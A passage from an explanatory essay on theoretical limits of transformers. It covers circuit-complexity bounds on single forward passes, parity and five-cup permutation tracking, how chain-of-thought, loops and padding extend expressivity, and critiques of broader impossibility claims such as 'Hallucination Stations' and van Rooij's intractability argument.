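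The proof is correct, but it covers only networks with one layer of adjustable weights. A second layer makes the problem easy. One neuron can fire when there is at least one black dot, the next when there are at least two, and so on. If the output neuron adds their signals with weights of +1, −1, +1 and so on, the total is 1 when the number of dots is odd and 0 when it is even. Minsky and Papert knew that their proofs did not cover deeper networks, but guessed that studying them would be unproductive. That guess was wrong, which is a reason to check what each newer theorem about transformers assumes and whether real models meet those assumptions.

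### Five cups and eight swaps

Many of the newer theorems concern tasks in which something changes step by step. A simple example uses five cups in a row, with balls A, B, C, D and E under cups 1 to 5. A conjuror repeatedly swaps the balls under two of the cups, and at the end the audience has to say which ball is under which cup. Suppose the swaps are 1↔2, 2↔3, 4↔5, 1↔4, 2↔5, 3↔4, 1↔5 and 2↔3.

Someone who applies the swaps in order would see the row change from ABCDE to BACDE, BCADE, BCAED, ECABD, EDABC, EDBAC, CDBAE and finally CBDAE. Eight swaps take eight steps this way, and each step can start only after the previous one has finished.

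Four helpers working at the same time can finish sooner. Each takes two consecutive swaps and works out what they would do to the row ABCDE, without knowing which balls will be there. The first helper finds that 1↔2 and 2↔3 turn ABCDE into BCADE, so cup 1 gets whatever was under cup 2, cup 2 gets whatever was under cup 3, and cup 3 gets whatever was under cup 1. Two such results combine into one in the same way.

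| Round | Swaps combined | Effect on ABCDE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | BCADE |
| 1 | 3 and 4 | EBCAD |
| 1 | 5 and 6 | AEDCB |
| 1 | 7 and 8 | ECBDA |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | ECABD |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | BDECA |
| 3 | 1 to 8 | CBDAE |

Each round halves the number of results left to combine, so eight swaps take three rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows with the number of swaps, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A single forward pass can therefore solve the problem at every length only if some other method needs a fixed number of rounds.

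With two cups, it is enough to count the swaps, because the balls have changed places if the number is odd. With more cups, the order of the swaps also matters. Doing 1↔2 and then 2↔3 turns ABC into BCA, but the opposite order gives CAB.

### TC0, NC1 and P

Complexity theorists, who study how much computation a task requires, describe parallel methods as circuits. A circuit is made of gates, which each compute a simple function of their inputs and output a 0 or a 1. Its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output, which is the number of rounds it needs if the gates in each round work simultaneously. Its size is the number of gates. In the classes below, size can grow only polynomially, or no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as *n*² or *n*³.

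AC0 contains the tasks that fixed-depth circuits can perform with AND, OR and NOT gates, with any number of inputs to each AND or OR gate. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1, so its circuits can count. In NC1, the depth can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, but each gate can have at most two inputs. The helpers' method fits in NC1 because five balls have only 120 arrangements and a small fixed circuit can combine any two of them. P contains every task that an ordinary computer, working one step at a time, can perform in polynomial time.

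AC0 is contained in TC0, TC0 in NC1, and NC1 in P. Theorists have proved that TC0 is larger than AC0. They strongly suspect that NC1 is larger than TC0, but nobody has even ruled out that TC0 equals P (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*).

In 1986, David Barrington proved that the five-cup problem is complete for NC1, meaning that it is in NC1 and that every other task in NC1 has a simple translation into a series of shuffles of five cups. So if a fixed number of rounds were enough for the cups, it would be enough for everything in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

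The translation uses a series of shuffles to test whether two conditions both hold. Let X be a shuffle that the conjuror performs only if the first condition holds, and Y a shuffle that depends on the second. The conjuror does X, does Y, undoes X and undoes Y. If either condition is false, the shuffles cancel out and the balls end up where they started. If both are true and X and Y are well chosen, the balls end up somewhere else, because the order of shuffles matters. With five cups, the whole series can serve as the X or Y of a larger series, and so on without limit, which is enough to build any logical formula. With four cups, three levels of nesting always return the balls to where they started. For that reason the four-cup problem is in TC0, while most theorists believe that the five-cup problem isn't.

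### What one forward pass can compute

In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, in one forward pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can compute only functions in TC0. Logarithmic precision means that the number of bits in each stored value grows with the logarithm of the input length. For example, numbering a million positions takes 20 bits.

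The proof replaces each part of the network with a small circuit. Attention is the hardest part, because it averages values from every position in the text, but majority gates can add up *n* numbers in a fixed number of rounds. Each layer therefore becomes a circuit of fixed depth, and so does the whole network, because its number of layers is fixed. This and Barrington's result together imply that one forward pass must fail on the five-cup problem at some length, if TC0 and NC1 differ.

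Real models typically store each number in 16 bits or fewer, however long the input is, which makes the limit stricter. If attention is spread equally over *n* positions, each gets 1/*n*, which rounds to zero at a fixed precision once *n* is large enough. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that fixed precision restricts a single forward pass to AC0, and the five-cup problem can be proved to be outside AC0 without relying on a conjecture. If the conjuror uses only the swaps 1↔2 and 3↔4, ball A ends up under cup 2 exactly when the number of 1↔2 swaps is odd. Deciding whether such a number is odd or even is the parity problem, and theorists proved in the 1980s that it isn't in AC0. Meiburg (2026) announced a computer-checked version of the proof in *Parity is not in AC0*.

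Another limit on transformers with logarithmic precision does not depend on any unproved conjecture. A computer can perform every task in TC0 with memory that grows only logarithmically with the size of the input, but some tasks provably need more. One is deciding whether a Sokoban puzzle has a solution, so no transformer of fixed depth can do that in a single pass for puzzles of every size.

These theorems don't give the length at which a particular model will fail, and that length could be very large. If each round of the helpers' method took three layers, a model with 60 layers could get through 20 rounds, enough for about a million swaps. The limit on a single forward pass can't explain why a piece vanished from Sotala's board, because the puzzle's solution was only 15 moves long and the model was also working through it in writing.

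Trained networks seem to learn something like the helpers' method. Belinda Li, Zifan Guo and Jacob Andreas (2025) trained language models to track a series of shuffles and found that the models consistently learned one of two methods. The first closely resembles combining neighbouring shuffles round by round. The second starts with a heuristic: it works out whether the total shuffle amounts to an odd or an even number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible arrangements. It then combines shuffles to find the right one. The models that used the first method tended to generalise better, so the algorithm alone worked somewhat better here than a patchwork of a heuristic and an algorithm.

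### The conjecture after the autumn of 2026

AI systems solved many famous problems in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but they don't appear to have settled whether TC0 equals NC1. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI had released by 7 October. One of the 40 concerns circuits of depth three, but none separates TC0 from NC1.

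In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. These classes concern circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of combining zeros and ones. The proofs show that such circuits need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a sum of products of the entries in a square table of numbers. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result doesn't imply the corresponding separation for ordinary circuits, which could be much more powerful, and that it gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

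Another November result does concern ordinary circuits. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that an OpenAI model proved the first lower bound of its kind that grows faster than the input. The bound is on the number of gates a circuit needs to check whether all the items in a list are different. This does not separate TC0 from NC1, which requires a task that no circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can perform. A circuit can check the list in a fixed number of rounds by comparing every pair of items, so the task is in AC0.

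The missing step may look small. Theorists have known since the 1990s that a circuit of majority-type gates with depth *d* needs at least about *n* to the power 1 + 1/2.41ᵈ connections to compute parity. In 2019, Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed that TC0 could be separated from NC1 by proving a bound of the same form for a problem like the five cups, with 2.41 replaced by constants arbitrarily close to 1. Nobody seems to have proved such a bound.

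Experts disagree about how soon such problems will be solved. Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that there are no good approaches to proving P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture of this type, and he doesn't expect to live to see a proof. Aaronson thinks a proof "is not far" (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026). Even a proof that P ≠ NP might not help here, because P and NP could differ while TC0 and NC1 were the same.

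The conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ could also be false. The AI companies recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems. In response, Aaronson (2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*) lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. Similar caution seems right for TC0 and NC1. If they are equal, the five-cup limit no longer holds for transformers with logarithmic precision, though it still holds at fixed precision.

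### Hahn's theorems and a transformer that computes parity

Suppose a ball is under one of two cups, and at each step a conjuror either swaps the cups or leaves them alone. Tracking the ball is the parity problem, which the perceptron could not solve. Michael Hahn's 2020 paper *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* contains two results about parity. Neither proves that the transformers in use can't solve it, though many people believe Hahn proved that transformers can't.

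Hahn studied transformers with hard attention, in which each head reads only the position with the highest score. Hahn showed that fixing a small share of the conjuror's steps can make the heads nearly always read those steps, so the transformer's answer can depend on only a limited number of the others. In a long enough series, some unfixed step has no effect on the answer, even though changing it from "leave" to "swap" moves the ball. So no transformer of this kind can compute parity at every length in one pass.

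The other result concerns soft attention, which nearly all real models use. Each head takes a weighted average over all positions. If one step out of 1,000 changes, the average changes by only about a thousandth, and under Hahn's assumptions the model's output changes very little too. Since a single step can reverse the correct answer, the model's confidence has to approach 50% as the series gets longer. But a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 50.01% still picks it every time, so the theorem rules out only confident answers on long inputs, not correct ones.

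David Chiang and Peter Cholak built such a transformer in 2022. Its first layer averages over the input to find the share of steps that are swaps, *k*/*n*. Each position *i* has the value *i*/*n* in its position code, so the network can find position *k* by matching the two values. The position codes also mark whether each position is odd or even, and the second layer reads this mark at position *k*. For swap, leave, swap, swap, *k* is 3, which is odd, so the ball has changed cups. Chiang and Cholak used layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales a network's activations, to amplify the tiny signal. This let them make the answers as confident as they liked at any input length, which Hahn's assumptions had excluded.

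Gradient descent rarely finds solutions of this type. Hahn and Mark Rofin showed in 2024 that when a transformer computes parity on long inputs, very small changes to its weights ruin the answer, so training has to find weights within a very small region. Ordinary transformers therefore fail at parity because they don't learn it, not because they can't express it.

Such limits are easy to overstate. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, list the addition of long numbers among the tasks that a transformer of fixed depth can't perform in one pass. In fact, addition is in AC0, because a circuit can work out all the carries at the same time. (Multiplication is in TC0, so these theorems don't explain the failures at long multiplication either.)

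### Extra layers, loops and padding

The most direct way past the limit on a single pass is to let the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input length. In 2022, Bingbin Liu and colleagues proved that this is enough for any task that involves tracking which of a fixed number of states a system is in. Their construction is much like the helpers' method. Doubling the number of swaps then adds only a fixed number of layers.

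A looped transformer gets the same effect without a bigger network by running its activations through the same block of layers several times. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) showed that, with logarithmic precision and enough padding, a transformer whose number of loops grows with the logarithm of the input length can perform exactly the tasks in TC1. This class is like TC0, except that the depth can also grow with the logarithm, and it contains everything in NC1, including the five-cup problem. Letting the number of loops grow with the square of the logarithm gives TC2, and so on. Together, these classes contain every task that many processors working in parallel can perform very quickly, but many theorists doubt that they cover all of P.

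Padding means adding meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, to the end of the input. It gives the model more positions to compute with but no more layers. For an input of *n* tokens, a layer of attention makes about *n*² comparisons, but some circuits in TC0 need *n*³ gates or more. Padding provides enough positions to compute these larger circuits. Svete and colleagues describe padded transformers with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision as equivalent to TC0, so padding by itself doesn't get past the limit that Merrill and Sabharwal found.

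Svete and colleagues also found that many other design choices don't affect what padded transformers can compute. Once each position has enough bits to store its own number, neither a wider network nor more than logarithmic precision expands what the model can compute. Nor does it matter whether attention is soft or divides its weight equally among the positions with the highest score. The model's power does depend on how many layers or loops it has, and on whether its precision grows with the input at all. At fixed precision, the same model is equivalent to AC0.

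### What written steps add

Almost all current language models have a fixed number of layers and don't loop, but they can write down intermediate steps. In the cup problem, a model can write BACDE after the first swap, BCADE after the second, and so on. Each forward pass then only has to combine the latest arrangement with the next swap, which a fixed number of layers can do.

The length of the chain of thought determines how much this helps. If it is proportional to the length of the input, a transformer can recognise every regular language. A regular language is a yes-or-no question about a text that can be answered by reading the text once and remembering only which of a fixed number of states you are in. The five-cup problem is of this type, with one state for each of the 120 arrangements.

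A much shorter chain of thought, with a number of tokens proportional to the logarithm of the input length, adds almost nothing. For an input of a million tokens, that might be 20 tokens. If each has two possible values, there are about a million possible chains. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. The number of chains grows only polynomially with the input length and the checks take a fixed number of rounds, so a transformer with logarithmic precision stays in TC0.

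At the other extreme, Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that transformers with chains of thought of polynomial length can perform exactly the tasks in P. Their proof assumes logarithmic precision and a form of attention that divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions. In it, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one cell at a time. At each step, the transformer writes a token that records the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. To read the current cell, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the machine's position, then retrieves the symbol the machine wrote when it was last there.

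A transformer that writes out enough intermediate steps can carry out any polynomial-time procedure, whether that procedure is a patchwork of specialised methods or a single general algorithm. This greatly weakens any argument that fixed depth prevents language models from reasoning.

Some precision and some information about position are necessary, however. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, studied transformers that, like the original of 2017, have one part that reads the input and another that writes, but with fixed precision and no position codes. Even when they write token by token, these models can only count how often each token occurs in the input, up to some maximum. Such a model could check that the conjuror made exactly five swaps of cups 1 and 2, but not whether they came before or after the others. It couldn't solve even the two-cup problem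 at every length. If it never stops writing, it eventually gets stuck in a loop. Real language models have position information, so this limit doesn't apply to them, but it shows how much the results depend on details that sound minor.

### How much a model has to write

If TC0 and NC1 differ, a chain of thought of logarithmic length is too short to track the five cups. Linear length is known to be enough, but for ordinary soft attention nobody seems to have closed the gap between the two.

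For hard attention there is a firmer answer. Bavandpour and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved that the chain of thought for parity has to grow in proportion to the input. The same must be true of the five-cup problem, because a conjuror who uses only 1↔2 and 3↔4 is asking a parity question. The proof doesn't carry over to soft attention, since Chiang and Cholak's transformer computes parity with no written steps at all. (The result of Baliga and Kim on long multiplication has a similar restriction.)

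A more general bound comes from comparing transformers with ordinary computers. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that, for an input of *n* tokens, a computer can reproduce a transformer's chain of thought of *t* tokens in roughly *n*² + *t*² steps. Some tasks are known to need about *n*³ steps with any algorithm. For these, *t*² must be at least about *n*³, so the chain of thought must have at least about *n*^1.5 tokens. For an input of 10,000 tokens, that suggests on the order of a million tokens, although the theorem leaves out constant factors that could change the number a lot.

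A looped model can track a million swaps of the cups in about 20 rounds of combining neighbours. A model with a fixed number of layers can make up for its lack of depth by writing out the arrangements, but it writes about a million of them. However, developers know how to train models to write out their steps, and anyone can check the arrangements in the text.

### Whether training finds steps that extend

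All these results about written steps concern what a transformer can do with some setting of its weights. Training has to find such a setting from examples of limited length, and the setting must also work on longer ones. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) examines when this is possible, and first shows that much of the power that written steps add is lost under this requirement.

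The analysis uses an idealised learner, which sees every correct chain of thought up to some length and chooses a simple transformer that fits them all. It favours rules that depend on the distance between two tokens, not on their exact positions, and that ignore most long-range differences in position. Earlier work showed that this learner succeeds on longer inputs when a short program in a language called C-RASP can perform the task. C-RASP programs mostly count tokens and compare the counts. In experiments, whether such a program exists has also been a good guide to whether real transformers can perform a task on longer inputs.

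Kraus and colleagues proved that, with a fixed vocabulary, any task with a chain of thought that a C-RASP program can produce is in TC0, however long the chain is. On any task outside TC0, the idealised learner will therefore fail on some longer inputs, no matter how much it has already seen. The five-cup problem is such a task if TC0 and NC1 differ. Writing out steps expands what a transformer can compute from TC0 to P, but this learner can still generalise reliably to longer inputs only on tasks in TC0.

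A model can compute parity by counting. For the input 1101, it writes "even, odd, even, odd" and stops when it has written one more word than there are ones in the input. The last word is the answer. The model doesn't need to find its place in the input, because it only compares two counts.

The natural method for five cups does require the model to find its place in the series. In the eight swaps above, 2↔3 occurs twice. The first time, 4↔5 comes next, and the second time, the series ends, so the last swap alone doesn't determine whether to apply 4↔5 or stop. Copying long strings with repeated parts is one of two obstacles Kraus and colleagues identified. The other is finding the latest value of something that has changed several times, which the Turing machine simulation has to do at every step.

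They remedy the first problem by giving every position its own label, which they call a signpost token. If the swaps are numbered and the model writes each swap's number when applying it, the two occurrences of 2↔3 are no longer identical. They remedy the second by recording changes instead of values. In the example, the ball under cup 1 changes from A to B, then from B to E, then from E to C. If the starting ball counts as an arrival, A, B and E have each arrived once and left once, while C has arrived once and not left. The model can therefore find the current ball by counting, without finding the latest entry.

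Kraus and colleagues proved that, with both remedies and an unlimited supply of signposts, the idealised learner can simulate any Turing machine on longer inputs than those it trained on, using a chain of thought proportional in length to the machine's running time. In their experiments, small transformers trained from scratch on parity, logical formulas and shuffles didn't generalise to longer inputs with ordinary chains of thought, but did better with more signposts and records of changes. Putting similar formats in the prompt also helped three ready-made models with 7 to 70 billion weights. For instance, models were better at working out a variable's final value when comments in the program recorded every change to it.

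The negative theorem is a weaker guide to current models than the practical advice. It guarantees failure at some length beyond the training length, but that might be twice as long or a billion times as long. Real training also differs from the idealised learner in many ways, and a model trained on very long texts may never receive an input long enough to make it fail. The positive theorem is idealised too, since real models have a fixed vocabulary and would have to build their labels from several tokens.

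Even so, the work suggests one reason models that can do each step may still lose their place in a long series. Meyerson and colleagues' million-move solution to the Tower of Hanoi avoided this difficulty because the model never had to find its place in a long text.

| Theorem | Main assumption | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| A perceptron needs a feature that depends on every dot to compute parity (1969) | Only one layer of adjustable weights | A second layer |
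| A transformer can't compute parity at every length in one pass (2020) | Hard attention | Soft attention |
| A transformer's confidence on parity approaches 50% as inputs get longer (2020) | Soft attention, with outputs that change smoothly | Layer normalisation |
| One forward pass can't solve the five-cup problem at every length (2023) | Fixed depth, logarithmic precision, and TC0 ≠ NC1 | Layers or loops that grow with the logarithm of the input, or a chain of thought of linear length |
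| One forward pass stays within AC0 | Fixed depth and fixed precision | Precision that grows with the input, more depth or a longer chain of thought |
| Padding doesn't take a transformer beyond TC0 | Fixed depth and polynomial padding | Loops |
| A chain of thought of logarithmic length doesn't go beyond TC0 (2024) | Logarithmic precision | A chain of thought of linear length, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| A chain of thought for parity must grow in proportion to the input (2025) | Hard attention | Soft attention |
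| Learned steps extend reliably to longer inputs only for tasks in TC0 (2026) | Fixed vocabulary and an idealised learner | Signpost tokens and records of changes |

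## Wider proofs that reasoning systems must fail

The theorems about shuffled cups concern one kind of task, but some researchers have drawn much broader conclusions from other proofs: that language models can't reliably combine two facts, that AI agents can't do or check difficult work, and that nobody can produce a human-like mind by training it on data. If any of these conclusions were right, some gaps in a model's patchwork would be permanent.

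### The birthday of Chopin's father

Suppose a prompt states that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin, and that Nicolas Chopin was born on 15 April 1771. To give the birthday of Frédéric's father, a reader has to look up the father and then his birthday. Mathematicians call this function composition, because the result of one function (father-of) becomes the input of another (birthday-of). *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves that a single attention layer can't do this reliably if the prompt lists enough people.

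Their proof divides the prompt among three people. Grace has the list of fathers, Faye has the list of birthdays and Xavier has the question. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier, but not to each other. Faye may know that the question is about Frédéric Chopin, but she doesn't know who his father was, so she can't pick out the right birthday. Xavier can be sure of the answer only if Faye's message describes her whole list.

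With *n* people and *n* possible birthdays, that takes *n* log₂ *n* bits. For example, with eight people and eight possible birthdays, each birthday takes three bits and the whole list takes 24. If Faye can send only 20 bits, she has 2²⁰ possible messages for 2²⁴ possible lists. Each message then stands for 16 lists on average, so Xavier can't tell which list is the real one.

An attention layer has the same problem. At the word "Chopin" in the question, each attention head takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, which has the form

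(*F* + *G* + *X*) / (*F′* + *G′* + *X′*)

Here *F* and *F′* come from the list of birthdays, *G* and *G′* from the list of fathers, and *X* and *X′* from the question. *F* consists of *d* numbers and *F′* is a single number. If the layer has *H* heads and stores each number in *p* bits, the list of birthdays can contribute at most *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits. The layer must therefore get some questions wrong whenever

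*H*(*d* + 1)*p* < *n* log₂ *n*

Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads, and each head produces 128 numbers of 16 bits. A single layer can therefore carry 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits, so it must sometimes fail if the prompt lists more than about 5,300 people. A list of 10,000 people needs about 132,900 bits, so roughly half are missing. If the lists are random, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least a third of the missing share, or about 17%.

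In their introduction, Peng and colleagues call function composition an inherent weakness of the transformer. In their discussion, they concede that the result no longer holds for models with several layers. A two-layer model can find the name of Chopin's father, Nicolas Chopin, in the first layer and his birthday in the second. They also point out that the proof hardly uses the list of fathers. After a long list of birthplaces, a one-layer model would fail even on "where was Einstein born?" if it had to give the answer at the last token. Language models do such lookups all the time, so we can infer very little from the theorem about models with dozens of layers.

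The bottleneck isn't specific to transformers either. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the bound to one layer of a state-space model, an alternative design that compresses what it has read into a memory of fixed size. A person who heard 10,000 birthdays before learning whose they needed would have a similar problem.

A chain of thought helps even a single-layer model, which can write down the father's name and then look up his birthday. For long chains of lookups, Peng and colleagues proved that the number of written steps must grow at least in proportion to √(*n*/(*Hdp*)), so a list 100 times as long can require ten times as many steps. This requirement is modest, since a model can write one name for each link in the chain.

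### What an extra layer is worth

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extended the result to any fixed number of layers. Its task is a chain of *L* lookups, each of which needs the previous result and another detail from the question. The prompt gives the lists in reverse order of use, followed by the question. In most language models, each position has access only to earlier text, so the positions holding the last list needed, which comes first in the prompt, have no information about which entry matters.

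They proved that a transformer with *L* layers can't perform this task if

*Hdp* ≤ *n*^(1/2⁴ᴸ)

where *n* is now the number of tokens in the prompt. A quite narrow transformer with *L* + 1 layers can do it, and so can a single layer that writes *L* intermediate steps. Unlike the theorem about the five cups, this one doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. It does depend on the one-way reading, since a network whose positions can all read the whole text needs only about log *L* layers.

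However, the theorem guarantees failure only on extremely long prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, *Hdp* is 65,536. For a single layer of that width, the exponent is 1/16, so failure is guaranteed only from 65,536¹⁶ tokens, or about 10⁷⁷. For two layers, the required number of tokens has more than 1,200 digits. For all 32 layers, the number of digits is itself a 40-digit number. Real failures could begin at far shorter lengths, as the sharper result for one layer suggests, but this theorem doesn't establish where. It does show that extra width is sometimes a very poor substitute for another layer, and that written steps can replace the missing layer.

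### Predicting when written steps help

In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (August 2026), Kurtulush made predictions about ordinary benchmarks, inspired by the multi-layer bound. Written reasoning would bring large gains in mathematics, where each step needs the result of the one before, but no gain or even a loss on questions about general knowledge and science. Kurtulush tested three open models, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen-2.5, which answered questions either almost immediately, usually within 32 tokens, or after reasoning in up to 2,048 tokens.

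Written reasoning raised accuracy in mathematics by 54 to 68 percentage points. On the knowledge and science questions, it changed accuracy by 0 to 4.6 points, so the predicted harm didn't appear. In programming, the larger Qwen model gained 23 points, but the smaller one lost 29, which Kurtulush doesn't explain.

The clearest evidence comes from sorting school mathematics problems by the number of calculations they need. These are the results for the larger Qwen model:

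| Calculations needed | Immediate answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The last row covers only 14 problems, but competition mathematics showed a similar decline. The gap between the two ways of answering also remained on versions of the school problems with different names and numbers, so memorised answers don't explain it.

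These results fit the general idea that a single pass has room for only a few dependent steps, but they don't test the theorem. Kurtulush calculates that the bound would apply to the smallest Qwen model only if the prompt had about 10 to the power 10³⁴ tokens. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of writing down intermediate results from the benefit of doing more computation. Kurtulush labels the mathematics benchmarks "P-complete", but that term describes how a problem's difficulty grows as its size increases without limit, so it doesn't properly apply to a fixed set of school problems with two to eight steps.

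Kurtulush also overstates an older theorem, writing that transformers are "provably unable to compute parity regardless of scale". Hahn proved this only for hard attention, and Chiang and Cholak's soft-attention transformer is a counterexample. The claim doesn't even help Kurtulush's case. The paper classifies the science questions as a form of parity problem, yet the models answered 82 to 95% of them correctly without written reasoning. If the classification and the claim were both right, they should have done far worse. (A language model that checked the classification agreed with it on only 1.5% of those questions.)

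### Tasks that need more work than one pass

A simpler argument is based on how much computation a model performs. Attention compares every pair of the *N* tokens in a prompt, using *d* numbers to represent each token, so one pass takes roughly *N*²*d* operations whatever the question is. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, report that one small Llama model performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any input of 17 tokens. They argue that if a task needs more operations than the model performs, the model can get it right only by accident. They conclude that language models and agents must fail at tasks where the number of operations needed grows with the cube of the task's size or faster, and can't generally check other agents' work on such tasks. Landymore brought the argument to a wide audience in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*.

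The premise is correct, because no machine can finish a computation in fewer operations than it requires. But the count covers only one pass, and a model runs another pass for every token it writes. One of Sikka and Sikka's examples is listing every string of *k* tokens. The list grows quickly with *k*, but so does the total work the model does in writing it. A transformer with a long enough chain of thought can carry out any polynomial-time procedure, including many that take more than *N*²*d* operations.

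Sikka and Sikka's example of matrix multiplication doesn't work even for a single pass. The usual method for multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers takes *n*³ multiplications. But the prompt has to contain both tables, so its length *N* is at least 2*n*², and *N*² is at least 4*n*⁴. With *n* = 100, the task takes a million multiplications, and *N*² is at least 400 million. A network may still be unable to arrange its operations correctly, but it has enough of them. Faster methods have also been known since 1969. Their proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which guarantees that some problems take more than a given amount of time, but not that any particular problem does.

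Checking an answer can also take much less computation than producing it. One way to check a claimed product *C* of two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B* is to choose a random column *v* of zeros and ones and compare *A*(*Bv*) with *Cv*. This takes about 3*n*² multiplications, and a wrong *C* passes at most half the time. After 20 independent checks, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is less than one in a million. For *n* = 1,000, the 20 checks take about 60 million multiplications, while computing the product the usual way takes a billion.

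Sikka and Sikka use the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, as their example of a task that is hard to check. They calculate that confirming the best route through 20 cities means comparing it with about 10¹⁷ others, but this is true only if the checker uses no shortcuts. A well-known method from the 1960s stores the best way to cover each subset of the cities and takes roughly 20² × 2²⁰ steps, or about 400 million. With many more cities, every known exact method can become impractically slow for people and ordinary computers as well as language models, so a language model's failure at such a task is not evidence that it lacks something people have.

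Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, partly because each pass still performs only a limited amount of work. That is a weak reason, since a computer's processor also completes long calculations by doing a small amount of work many times. Their other reason is that models produce too few reasoning tokens for many tasks. This is a real constraint, but a model that can run programs can often avoid it, as Claude did with Sotala's sliding puzzle.

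Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one model can, and cite Minsky's *The Society of Mind* in support. They also mention combining models with more rigorous programs. Since agents usually call a model many times and give it tools, this concession undercuts most of their conclusion about agents. Their argument does show that an immediate answer can't contain the result of an arbitrarily long calculation, which is true of any system with a time limit.

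### Learning to behave like a person

A different kind of proof concerns training instead of the finished model. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including those not yet invented. Dr Ingenia has to find a program below a certain size that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. The program may be fast to run, and the data guarantee that a suitable one exists, but van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that no method can find one in a reasonable time as the situations become more complex.

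The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example in the input is a string of bits with a yes-or-no label. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to determine which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that, under standard assumptions, the problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a reasonable time for large inputs. Encryption gives some idea of why. If a short program uses a secret key to produce the labels, they follow an exact rule but can look random to anyone without the key.

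Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the program it produced on new ones. If the program beat chance, there would be a rule behind the labels, and if repeated attempts failed, there would almost certainly be no rule. The method would solve an intractable problem quickly, so no such method can exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will at best be "decoys", which seem human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because engineers who could make and combine the pieces in a reasonable time would have a fast way to make the whole. So if the theorem applied to human behaviour, engineers could train neither a human-like patchwork nor a human-like general algorithm.

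Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof is about the wrong data. The proof requires a method that can learn from any examples a fast program can generate, including ones that look like encrypted text. Dr Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. For instance, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. A method could use this structure and still be useless at Perfect-vs-Chance.

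Guerzhoy illustrates the error by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the argument would also prove that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues give Dr Ingenia perfect data and a very low standard for success, so they say the real task must be harder. But, as Guerzhoy points out, they also made their version of the task harder in one respect, by requiring the method to work on arbitrary data.

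One could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can encrypt text with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes some unlearnable examples. Guerzhoy answers that the data might include their working, which could make the examples much easier to learn from. If the data left out a secret key, no learner could predict the encrypted text, but neither could another person. A successful repair would have to define "human-like" precisely and prove that human behaviour itself is hard to learn. It would also have to account for learning methods that happen to suit such data, as some network designs suit photographs.

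This reply seems decisive against the proof, although Guerzhoy doesn't claim that human-like AI is feasible. Language models also predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI systems fall short of even Dr Ingenia's low standard. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that intractability arises only as situations become more complex, but the theorem doesn't determine how complex they must be.

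### Hard in general, easy in particular

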